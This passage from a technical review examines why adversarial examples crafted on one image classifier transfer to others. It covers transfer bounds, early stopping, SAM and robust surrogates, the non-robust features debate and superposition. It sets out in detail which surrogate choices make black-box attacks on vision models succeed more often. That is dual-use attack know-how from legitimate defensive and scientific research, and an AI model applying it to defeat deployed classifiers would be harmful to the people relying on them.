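Here $J'$ is the model's loss for the wrong label with the lowest loss, and $\bar\sigma$ is the largest curvature anywhere in the data. If the loss is strongly curved, an attack can fool the surrogate without moving far along its initial gradient, so success on the surrogate is weaker evidence that the attack will fool the target. A smoother surrogate has a larger $c_s$, which makes the condition easier to meet.

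Since no attack works on every image, the full bound is a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge(1-\alpha)-(\gamma_s+\gamma_t)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_s(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_t}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_t}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$$

The attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$. The surrogate and target have error rates $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ on clean images, and $R_{\min}$ is their lowest alignment on any image. Here, an attack transfers if both models classify the original image correctly and the altered version wrongly.

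The bound gives the direction of each effect but no useful estimate of its size. The distance $c_s$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$, and $c_t$ is positive if the target confidently classifies even one image correctly and still does so after the attack. The right-hand side can then be positive only if $R_{\min}$ is above 0.5. The best average alignment in the table above is 0.219, and the minimum must be lower, so the formula gives only a negative lower bound on the transfer rate for these networks.

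*TRS* also contains an upper bound, which applies to targeted attacks with small budgets:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_s+\xi_t}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on clean images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has on the attacker's chosen label before the attack, $B$ limits the size of both models' gradients, and $R_{\max}$ is their highest alignment. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast either gradient can change, so that $\|\nabla J(x_1)-\nabla J(x_2)\|_2\le\beta\|x_1-x_2\|_2$ for any two inputs. This measure is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues use because it covers all inputs, not only natural images.

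The square root appears because a single step can't fully follow two different gradients. The best step that affects both models equally bisects the angle between their gradients and has $\sqrt{(1+R)/2}$ of the full effect on each. That is 100% for identical gradients and 71% for perpendicular ones. Making the gradients perpendicular therefore reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71, so low alignment alone doesn't give a tight limit if the gradients are large or change quickly.

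This explains why smoothness appears to have opposite effects in the two papers. In a smooth model, the gradient at the original image remains a good guide to the loss throughout the perturbation budget. If the two models' gradients are well aligned there, an attack that follows one will probably work on the other. If they are poorly aligned, the attack is unlikely to find a shared weakness further away. Zhang and colleagues smooth only the surrogate and seek high alignment, which increases transfer. The *TRS* method smooths every model in the group and pushes their alignment towards zero, which limits transfer. Its smoothing penalty also shrinks the gradients, which makes each model less sensitive.

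In *TRS*, a group of CIFAR-10 models trained only for low alignment had 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Penalising the gradient size at each training image raised accuracy to 15.7%, and penalising the largest gradient near each image raised it to 50.5%. These were white-box attacks on the whole group, so the gains partly reflect lower sensitivity and don't directly measure transfer between members.

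### Stopping the training early

A much simpler change is to stop training the surrogate before it reaches its best accuracy. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi saved a copy of each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and compared the copies as surrogates. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a DenseNet-121's accuracy to 15.9%, while those from an undertrained copy reduced it to 2.2%. Both used the same attack and a perturbation budget of about 13 brightness levels. The undertrained copy had a higher loss on clean validation images, so greater accuracy can't explain its advantage.

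Alignment accounts for only part of the improvement. It rose sharply after epoch 30, as transfer improved, but in many pairs of networks it stayed high later in training while transfer got worse. For every surrogate except MobileNetV2, the loss curvature dipped at the best epoch and rose afterwards. This fits the account based on smoothness and alignment.

Miller and Vosoughi's ImageNet results are also relevant to depth. The table shows two targets' accuracy after attacks from a shallow and a deep surrogate, first with each surrogate fully trained and then with its best undertrained copy. Lower accuracy means more transfer.

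| Surrogate | MobileNetV2 target | GoogLeNet target |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | 15.6% → 11.6% | 24.1% → 18.3% |
| **DenseNet-121** | 21.3% → 11.3% | 30.7% → 18.2% |

When both surrogates were fully trained, the shallower ResNet-18 outperformed the deeper network against both targets by about six percentage points. Undertrained copies of the two surrogates performed equally well. In this case, the deeper network's disadvantage came from what it learned late in training, not from its depth itself.

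However, the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and the two come from different families. Not all deep networks benefit from early stopping, either. MobileNetV2 has more than 50 layers, but as a surrogate it gained almost nothing from early stopping on ImageNet, perhaps because its curvature did not dip during training.

### Why early stopping helps

One common explanation for why early stopping improves transfer is that networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, so a surrogate stopped early relies more on robust features. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this by training surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. Transfer from both surrogates peaked at about the same epochs and then fell. If the explanation were right, the surrogate trained on non-robust features should have kept improving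 as it learned more of them, and the one trained on robust features should have become steadily worse after the initial phase.

They also reversed the test, using a surrogate trained on ordinary images against targets trained on the altered datasets. The same early-stopped surrogate worked best against both kinds of target. This is strong evidence against a simple shift from robust to non-robust features during training, though the kind of feature may still matter for transfer.

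Gubri and colleagues found that the timing of the transfer peak depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Their CIFAR-10 schedule divided this rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer to all nine targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the cut, the peak moved with it, unless the cut came before the network had finished its initial learning. Without a cut, transfer levelled off instead of peaking. In Miller and Vosoughi's experiments, transfer also improved at epoch 30, when they first cut the learning rate.

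The sharpness of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the weights, dropped suddenly at each cut and then slowly rose. Gubri and colleagues argue that the network first settles into a broad valley and later falls into narrow holes, where its learned representations are too specific to transfer well.

Training with SAM tests this, since SAM avoids sharp regions directly. A ResNet-50 trained with SAM on CIFAR-10 had an average transfer rate of 79.7%, compared with 56.7% for a fully trained ordinary surrogate and 70.5% for the ordinary surrogate at its best epoch. The SAM surrogate also didn't need early stopping. Transfer improved further when SAM searched a much wider neighbourhood of the weights than usual, even though this reduced accuracy on clean images.

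The sharpness of the loss in weight space differs from its curvature in input space. Zhang and colleagues found that methods acting on the weights smoothed the input loss less, and less reliably, than the gradient penalties did. In their experiments, SAM helped mainly by improving alignment. Flat regions may therefore help mainly because networks in them learn gradients similar to those of other networks, and partly because the input loss is smoother.

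Flatness doesn't fully replace mild robustness either. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a wide neighbourhood beat mild adversarial training on every target Gubri and colleagues tried. On ImageNet, each method did better on five of the ten targets, and mild adversarial training was much better on ViT (17.4% vs. 4.0%). Mildly robust surrogates seem to have some property besides flatness that helps them transfer to very different architectures.

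### Robust surrogates against robust targets

When the target is adversarially trained, a more robust surrogate usually works better. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks on such targets succeeded more often as they made the surrogate more robust. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained VGG-16, the transfer rate was 22.5% with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 69.6% with a ResNet-18 trained the same way as the target. They also found that adversarially training the surrogate raised the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of an adversarially trained target from 0.131 to 0.178.

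Awad and colleagues found that adversarially training the surrogate had a large effect across many architectures. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.09% accuracy on examples from ordinary surrogates, but only 13.16% on examples from adversarially trained ones. Both averages cover the same targets, so the difference comes from the surrogates. The paper's comparison between adversarially trained and ordinary targets is harder to interpret, because the adversarially trained targets classified only 59% to 69% of clean images correctly and the test included images they already got wrong.

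Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models share a reliance on meaningful parts of the picture. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responds mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responds more to feathers and background. A few such pictures illustrate the idea but can't establish that this shared reliance causes the transfer.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a much smaller benefit. They ran nine attacks on 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets and 17 defended ImageNet targets. Against these defended targets, even the weakest of their defended surrogates beat the undefended ones, but by an average of only 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Against undefended targets, defended surrogates did worse by at least 49 points on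 CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Awad and colleagues had instead found that adversarially trained surrogates did slightly better against undefended targets.

The perturbation budgets could explain much of this disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their models against perturbations of 2 brightness levels and attacked with 16. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, the same budgets the standard benchmark uses for these defences. Relative to the attack, Fenaux and colleagues' surrogates were strongly robust, while Awad and colleagues' were only mildly robust. Smoothness also helps more when the attack budget is larger. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, adversarial training raised transfer to an ordinary VGG-16 by 3.5 points at an attack budget of 4 levels and by 34.8 points at 16.

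Fenaux and colleagues also report that the degree of robustness matters little among defended surrogates. For each dataset, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model. Springer and colleagues found that the degree of robustness matters a great deal, but they started from an ordinary network and kept the architecture fixed. The defended models in Fenaux and colleagues' study were all more than mildly robust, and they differed in architecture and training method as well as robustness.

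The choice of surrogate also affects how to interpret Djilani and colleagues' results for larger robust targets, because they usually used a surrogate with ordinary training. According to Fenaux and colleagues, testing only with undefended surrogates can understate a target's loss of accuracy under attack by a factor of up to 3.73. A fairer test would use robust surrogates of several sizes to attack robust targets of several sizes. Awad and colleagues had the models for this, but they tested transfer only from small surrogates to larger targets.

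## Non-robust features shared between models

Gradient alignment measures how much two networks share directions that raise the loss, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks share any. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the shared directions come from the training data. Ordinary images, they argue, contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can change. Classifiers learn these features because any predictive pattern helps reduce the training loss. Two networks trained on similar images learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that fools one often fools the other.

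### The definition

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

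$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but isn't robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge0$.

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a toy dataset in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Suppose each image has one bold pixel and 1,000 faint ones. The bold pixel equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each faint pixel equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single faint pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 1,000 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

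An attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.2 lowers the bold pixel's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.70, so the bold pixel is a robust feature. The same attack can shift every faint pixel past zero, which changes the correlation of their scaled average from 0.95 to −0.95. Training a classifier only for accuracy encourages it to rely on the faint pixels, which indicate the wrong label under this attack.

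### Training on mislabelled images

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels matched nothing but an adversarial perturbation:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a wrong class, either at random or by a fixed rule that always moves to the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image towards that class with 100 steps of PGD, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.
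4. Label the perturbed image with the wrong class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone.
6. Test it on clean images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as cats labelled "deer". The networks still learned to classify clean images. The table also gives results for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a budget of 3.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
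|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| **Random wrong labels** | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| **Fixed-rule wrong labels** | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is lower but more convincing. With random labels, a perturbation may slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network could learn from that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this concern in *Discussion and Author Responses* and point out that the fixed rule removes it. Under the fixed rule, every picture that looks like a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned the visible shapes would label clean images of cats as deer. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave 43.7% of clean images the correct label and only 16.2% the shifted label.

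Ilyas and colleagues also built the fixed-rule dataset with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. A network trained on this version gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. It had learned the visible shapes, so building a dataset this way doesn't by itself produce clean accuracy.

Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interprets the result as a kind of distillation, in which a new model copies an old one by learning from its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new model has a different architecture, so the new model can't be copying the old one's weights. It could only be copying features, as they claim.

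### From shared features to transfer

Relabelling shows that ordinary attacks alter useful features. For this to explain transfer, separately trained networks must also learn many of the same non-robust features and use them in similar ways.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same features by training five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset built with the ResNet-50. They then measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool by transfer, including with targeted attacks. The shared-feature account predicts this result, but five architectures is a small sample, and those that resemble a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

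Comparing the networks' wrong labels is a more specific test. If a perturbation makes the surrogate classify an image as a dog by adding a dog's non-robust features, the target should also label it "dog", not just misclassify it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet images and compared the labels from five networks. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, even though there were 999 possible wrong labels.

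Some of that agreement would occur without shared non-robust features. A network that misclassifies one breed of terrier will probably predict another, whatever the perturbation contains. In a test with 100 aircraft types, Waseda and colleagues found that when an untargeted attack caused two networks to make different wrong predictions, both predictions tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer.

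Targeted attacks avoid much of this problem. Liu and colleagues chose target classes far from the true one and found that the chosen label appeared in another network's top five predictions only 1% to 11% of the time. Success depends heavily on the attack, however, so these low rates may not be strong evidence against shared features. Later targeted attacks by Springer and colleagues often succeeded against convolutional targets, even from an ordinary surrogate.

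On three datasets with ten classes each, Waseda and colleagues found that most of the adversarial examples that fooled a target model were given the same wrong label by the target and the surrogate. The rate of these shared mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, though partly because shared mistakes make up most of the transfers. But the two models still made different mistakes on some examples, even when they had the same architecture and starting weights. In one targeted one-step attack, different mistakes made up around 20% of cases. Larger perturbations produced more shared mistakes without reducing the different ones.

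Waseda and colleagues attribute the different mistakes to how heavily each network uses each feature. For example, two linear classifiers could both use the 1,000 faint pixels, with weights that rise from the first pixel to the last in classifier A and fall in classifier B. If each faint pixel averages 0.11 times the label, both are more than 99% accurate. If an attack reverses the first 500 pixels' correlation with the label, A is right about 93% of the time and B about 7%. Reversing all 1,000 would fool both, so whether an example transfers depends on which shared features the attack changes.

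They also perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that each one pushed one ResNet-18 towards one wrong class and a second ResNet-18 towards another. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images with the first set of wrong labels reached 50.1% accuracy on clean images, and one trained with the second set reached 59.2%. The same images therefore carried useful features of two different wrong classes.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

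Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that use no shared features. The attack pushes a ResNet-18, $f$, towards a wrong class $t$ while ten other ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, keep recognising the true class $y$. It minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

over images $x'$ within the perturbation budget. Nakkiran tried the finished examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in building them, then repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment. All the attacks in the table are targeted. The maximum-norm budget was 8/255 and the Euclidean budget 2.5.

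| Attack | Success on $f$ | Success on new network | Accuracy after retraining, correct labels | Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD, maximum norm** | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| **Nakkiran, maximum norm** | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| **PGD, Euclidean** | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| **Nakkiran, Euclidean** | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fool their own network almost every time, but only PGD's examples transfer well or can train a new network to classify clean images. An adversarial example can therefore work by reversing a feature that predicts the label in the data, or by exploiting a quirk of one network, which Nakkiran calls a bug, and success on the surrogate doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Nakkiran describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of both, much like the earlier split into shared and private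 parts.

The attack is designed to avoid transfer, so low transfer to the ten networks is expected. The formula does not guarantee that the examples will also fail on a new network, or that a network trained on them will learn nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues take these results as support for their account and report that the new dataset falls on the trend line of their five-architecture test. The results also weaken the distillation objection, because these labels match the source network's answers just as closely, but a network trained on them learns nothing about clean images.

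Nakkiran also gives a case in which bugs arise without any non-robust features in the ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 is trained until it fits 99.9% of the training labels, including wrong ones, changing the pixels by 0.01 changes its predictions on almost every test image. The same network is still robust after one pass through the data.

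Nakkiran objects that, under the formal definition, every dataset with a robust feature also has non-robust ones. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that equals it on every natural image but reverses its value very close to each image. This function is equally useful but not robust. A feature that meets the definition can therefore explain an attack only if networks learn it, which may depend on their architecture and training.

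### Links to visible shapes and to the training method

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, instead of unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained classifiers on relabelled images in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these classifiers on unrelated images that they had changed until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to them much as it did to the real test images. Only robust features should be useful on the changed images, so a classifier whose features were unrelated to the robust ones would do no better than chance.

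On nine-class ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, the classifiers scored 24% to 31% after training with random wrong labels and 22% to 24% with the fixed rule. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, they scored 21% to 23% with random wrong labels and 11% to 14% with the fixed rule. The fixed rule is the stricter test, and its CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance, so the evidence for entanglement is much stronger on ImageNet. If entanglement is common, it helps explain why models share non-robust features, since networks that recognise the same animals will encounter the same features, such as whiskers.

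Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They compared four training paradigms: supervised learning, which uses labels; contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They built their datasets using a second design from Ilyas and colleagues, which changes a random image until it produces the same response in a chosen network's last hidden layer as a training image does. The resulting dataset is non-robust if the chosen network is an ordinary supervised one and robust if it was adversarially trained.

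Li and colleagues trained each kind of model on both datasets and then fitted a linear classifier to its learned representations. On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset gave at least 79% of the accuracy that original images gave in every paradigm. The non-robust dataset worked well for supervised learning but gave only 31% in the worst paradigm. Non-robust features extracted from the other kinds of model were also most useful within their own paradigm. For example, those from a contrastive model gave 60% accuracy in contrastive learning and 19% in supervised learning.

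Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between supervised ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet. Part of this gap comes from the attack's loss function. Attacks with the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simplified version that just moved the image's representation away from its starting point reduced it to 33.2%.

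Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training paradigm, not real features. This standard is stricter than the definition above, which requires only that a pattern predict the label. For transfer between ordinary classifiers, their results support Ilyas and colleagues, because usefulness and transfer weaken together. The results also imply that a large target may resist adversarial examples from a surrogate trained differently for reasons unrelated to size.

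### What the account predicts about size

The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't include capacity, so the account predicts an effect of size only if capacity changes which features a network learns or how heavily it uses them. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, saying that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the features that cause adversarial examples.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an extreme case, a task in which adversarial examples don't transfer between linear and quadratic models. Waseda and colleagues explain that the task's digit images contain an added XOR pattern, in which the class depends on whether exactly one of two marks is present. Neither mark alone predicts the class, so a linear model can't use the pattern, but a quadratic model can because it multiplies pixel values together.

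For ordinary networks, a simple calculation shows what different assumptions would imply. It is an illustration, not a result from any of these papers. Suppose a small network uses 100 features and a large network uses the same 100 plus 300 others, all with equal weight and in perpendicular directions. Each feature that is useful on clean images adds $\eta$ to the correct class's lead. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, spread evenly over the surrogate's $n$ features, moves each by $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. If the target shares $k$ of those features and has $u$ useful ones, its answer changes when

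$$\frac{k\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}>u\,\eta\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad\varepsilon>\eta\,\frac{u\sqrt n}{k}$$

The result depends on what the extra 300 features are. The table gives the budget needed, in multiples of $\eta$, with the surrogate named first. A lower number means easier transfer.

| Extra features in large networks | Small to small | Small to large | Large to small | Large to large |
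|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful, and the same in all large networks** | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| **Useful, but different in each** | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| **Not useful, and different in each** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If the extra features are useful, large targets are harder to fool with examples from a small surrogate, because the attack leaves most of the target's evidence for the correct class unchanged. Transfer from large to small is then easier than from small to large. This fits the ImageNet results, where larger targets misclassified fewer transferred examples. If large networks also learn the same extra features as each other, a large surrogate works better than a small one against a large target, as happened in a few of the ImageNet comparisons.

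The digit results, where shallow surrogates did best and the target's depth hardly mattered, fit the bottom row instead. The extra patterns in that row don't predict the label, so they aren't non-robust features but something closer to Nakkiran's bugs. Shared features can therefore explain why adversarial examples transfer on digits, but something like overfitting must explain why they transfer better from shallow surrogates.

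### Experiments that vary the networks

Waseda and colleagues come closest to varying capacity in the relabelling experiment. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, with a convolutional network of about 1.2 million parameters and a fully connected one of about 400,000, counted from their layer sizes. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment, they attacked two networks of the same design at once, pushing them towards different wrong classes. They then trained a new network on either set of wrong labels. Each cell gives its two accuracies on clean images:

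| Networks attacked | New convolutional network | New fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| **Two convolutional** | 81.9%, 82.4% | 66.2%, 67.1% |
| **Two fully connected** | 79.0%, 77.6% | 80.5%, 81.4% |

The larger, convolutional network learned well from both kinds of perturbation. The smaller one scored about 81% with perturbations built on its own design, so it isn't weak in general, but it learned less from those built on the larger network. This difference would make sense if the larger network used most of the smaller one's features plus some that the smaller one can't easily learn. But the two networks differ in design as well as size, and convolution alone could produce the gap.

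Such comparisons can be fragile, as a CIFAR-10 result from the same experiments shows. A new ResNet-18 trained with perturbations built on two VGG-16 networks reached 63.5% accuracy using one set of wrong labels and 11.0%, close to guessing, using the other. The two VGG-16s had the same starting weights and differed only in the randomness of training. A single failure to learn therefore doesn't show that an architecture can't use another's features. A cleaner test would vary the width or depth of one design, repeat each training run and measure transfer between the same networks.

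The wrong labels in the experiment by Liu and colleagues show no clear effect of depth either. VGG-16 gave the same wrong label as ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 on 22.9%, 18.1% and 19.2% of the images both networks got wrong. Each percentage is based on about 80 images, so the largest gap is roughly four images. Among the ResNets, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 agreed most often, at 40%, while each agreed with ResNet-152 about 29% of the time.

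## Features packed into too few dimensions

Two networks that learn the same non-robust features must each store them, often in a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of 512 units. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as superposition formed. They also tentatively suggested that adversarial examples would transfer between networks if correlations in the data largely determine how networks arrange their features.

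### Seven directions in a plane

Suppose a network must distinguish seven classes using a layer with only two dimensions. Each class $c$ has a direction $w_c$ of length 1, and its score is the dot product of $w_c$ with the layer's activity $h$. Seven directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another. If they are evenly spaced in order, moving $h$ one unit along class 1's direction raises the score of class 1 by 1 and the scores of classes 2 and 7 by 0.62. It also lowers the scores of classes 3 and 6 by 0.22 and those of classes 4 and 5 by 0.90. Researchers call these effects on the other classes interference.

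Interference does little harm when an input contains only a few features, but an attacker can change many at once. Suppose the input is a list of seven numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network multiplies each class's direction by its evidence and adds up the results to get $h$. This is the smallest change that brings class 2's score level with class 1's:

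| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| **2** | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| **3** | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| **4** | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| **5** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **6** | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| **7** | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but any further change in the same direction makes the network output class 2. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 7, which seem unrelated to the mistake. The perturbation's Euclidean length is 0.16. With seven dimensions and perpendicular directions, the smallest such perturbation would have a length of 0.49 and would leave classes 1 and 2 with equal evidence, so a tie would be the correct output.

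### The best perturbation and the effect of a rotation

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation for any linear network of this kind. A matrix $E$ turns the input into the layer's activity, $h=Ex$. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes class $b$'s lead over class $a$ by

$$(w_b-w_a)\cdot E\delta=\delta\cdot E^\top(w_b-w_a)$$

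As in the first-order attack, the best perturbation under a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ follows the last factor:

$$\delta^\star=\varepsilon\,\frac{E^\top(w_b-w_a)}{\|E^\top(w_b-w_a)\|_2}$$

The formula is exact here because the network is linear. Superposition explains the shape of the perturbation. In the seven-class example, the change to class $i$'s evidence is proportional to $w_i\cdot(w_b-w_a)$, which would be zero for every class except $a$ and $b$ if the directions were perpendicular. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

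Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two networks share the same attack directions if their features differ only by a rotation or reflection. Let $Q$ be such a transformation, so that $Q^\top Q=I$, and let the second network have $E'=QE$ and $w'_c=Qw_c$. Then

$$E'^\top(w'_b-w'_a)=E^\top Q^\top Q(w_b-w_a)=E^\top(w_b-w_a)$$

The two networks can have completely different weights and still have a gradient alignment of 1.

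Attacks can fail to transfer even between networks with the same number of dimensions. In an example from the paper, two networks each place three classes in a plane, with classes 1 and 2 perpendicular. Class 3 lies halfway between them in one network and on the far side of class 1 in the other. The best perturbations for turning class 1 into class 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.71 between the two networks. For turning class 1 into class 3, the similarity is −0.49, so an attack built on one network would make the other less likely to predict class 3.

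### When the data fix the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues tested these results on small linear networks trained to find the class with the most evidence. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. The perturbations that PGD found had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction. A close match is nearly guaranteed in a linear network, but the match was equally good when they added a nonlinear step at the output.

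The transfer experiment involved training ten networks with different random seeds on each of three kinds of data. In the first, evidence for each class varied independently. In the second, classes came in pairs that tended to appear together. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together in ways that reduce interference between them, so stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements.

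The table shows how similar the arrangements were between seeds, measured by the correlation between the two networks' sets of cosines, and how often attacks transferred:

| Correlations in the data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| **Pairs** | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| **Ring** | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

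The paper illustrates the transfer rates with seven classes in two dimensions. Paired correlations made the arrangements in the larger networks only slightly more similar than independent data did, so weak correlations may not be enough to produce much transfer there. The experiment shows how a shared arrangement can cause transfer, but it doesn't test the effect of size because the surrogate and target had the same width.

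### What superposition predicts about width

Other experiments by Stevinson and colleagues did vary the width. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. They then varied the number of classes in layers of two and five dimensions and measured accuracy under attack:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer with 2 dimensions** | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
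| **Layer with 5 dimensions** | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls in both rows as the classes become more crowded. It is below 100% even with one class per dimension, probably because the figures include the networks' ordinary mistakes. The effect of width is clearest between layers with similar numbers of classes. A two-dimensional layer with eight classes kept 11.1% accuracy, while a five-dimensional layer with ten classes kept 87.2%. A narrower network should therefore be easier to fool if the number of features stays fixed.

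Superposition also implies that attacks should transfer best between narrow networks whose feature arrangement the data have fixed, and poorly if either network is wide. In the seven-class example, a perturbation slightly longer than 0.16 fools every two-dimensional network with the same arrangement, but not a seven-dimensional network with perpendicular directions. An attack built on the seven-dimensional network would need a length of 0.49 to fool the two-dimensional one, and at that length it would also change the correct answer.

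The ImageNet results fit this only in part. ResNet-101 has 2,048 units in its last layer before the class scores, four times as many as ResNet-18, and it was harder to fool with examples from other families. But ResNet-18's examples fooled VGG-13, which has 4,096 units in that layer, more often than they fooled DenseNet-121, which has 1,024. DenseNet-161 was also harder to fool than DenseNet-121, although both have more units in this layer than there are classes.

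Crowding among the classes can't explain why the shallower networks were better surrogates in Wu and colleagues' digit experiments, because every hidden layer had 500 units for only ten classes, whatever the network's depth. The networks might have had finer features in superposition, but the experiments didn't measure that.

A wider network also doesn't necessarily have less superposition, because it may learn more features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that larger language models do learn more features, citing the larger dictionaries researchers need to describe them. If the number of features grew in proportion to width, the amount of superposition would stay the same and this prediction about size would no longer follow.

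### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. They varied its width from one-fifth of the number of classes to the full number and trained five networks at each width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the score of every class other than the original and the new one. They then correlated these changes with the ones predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

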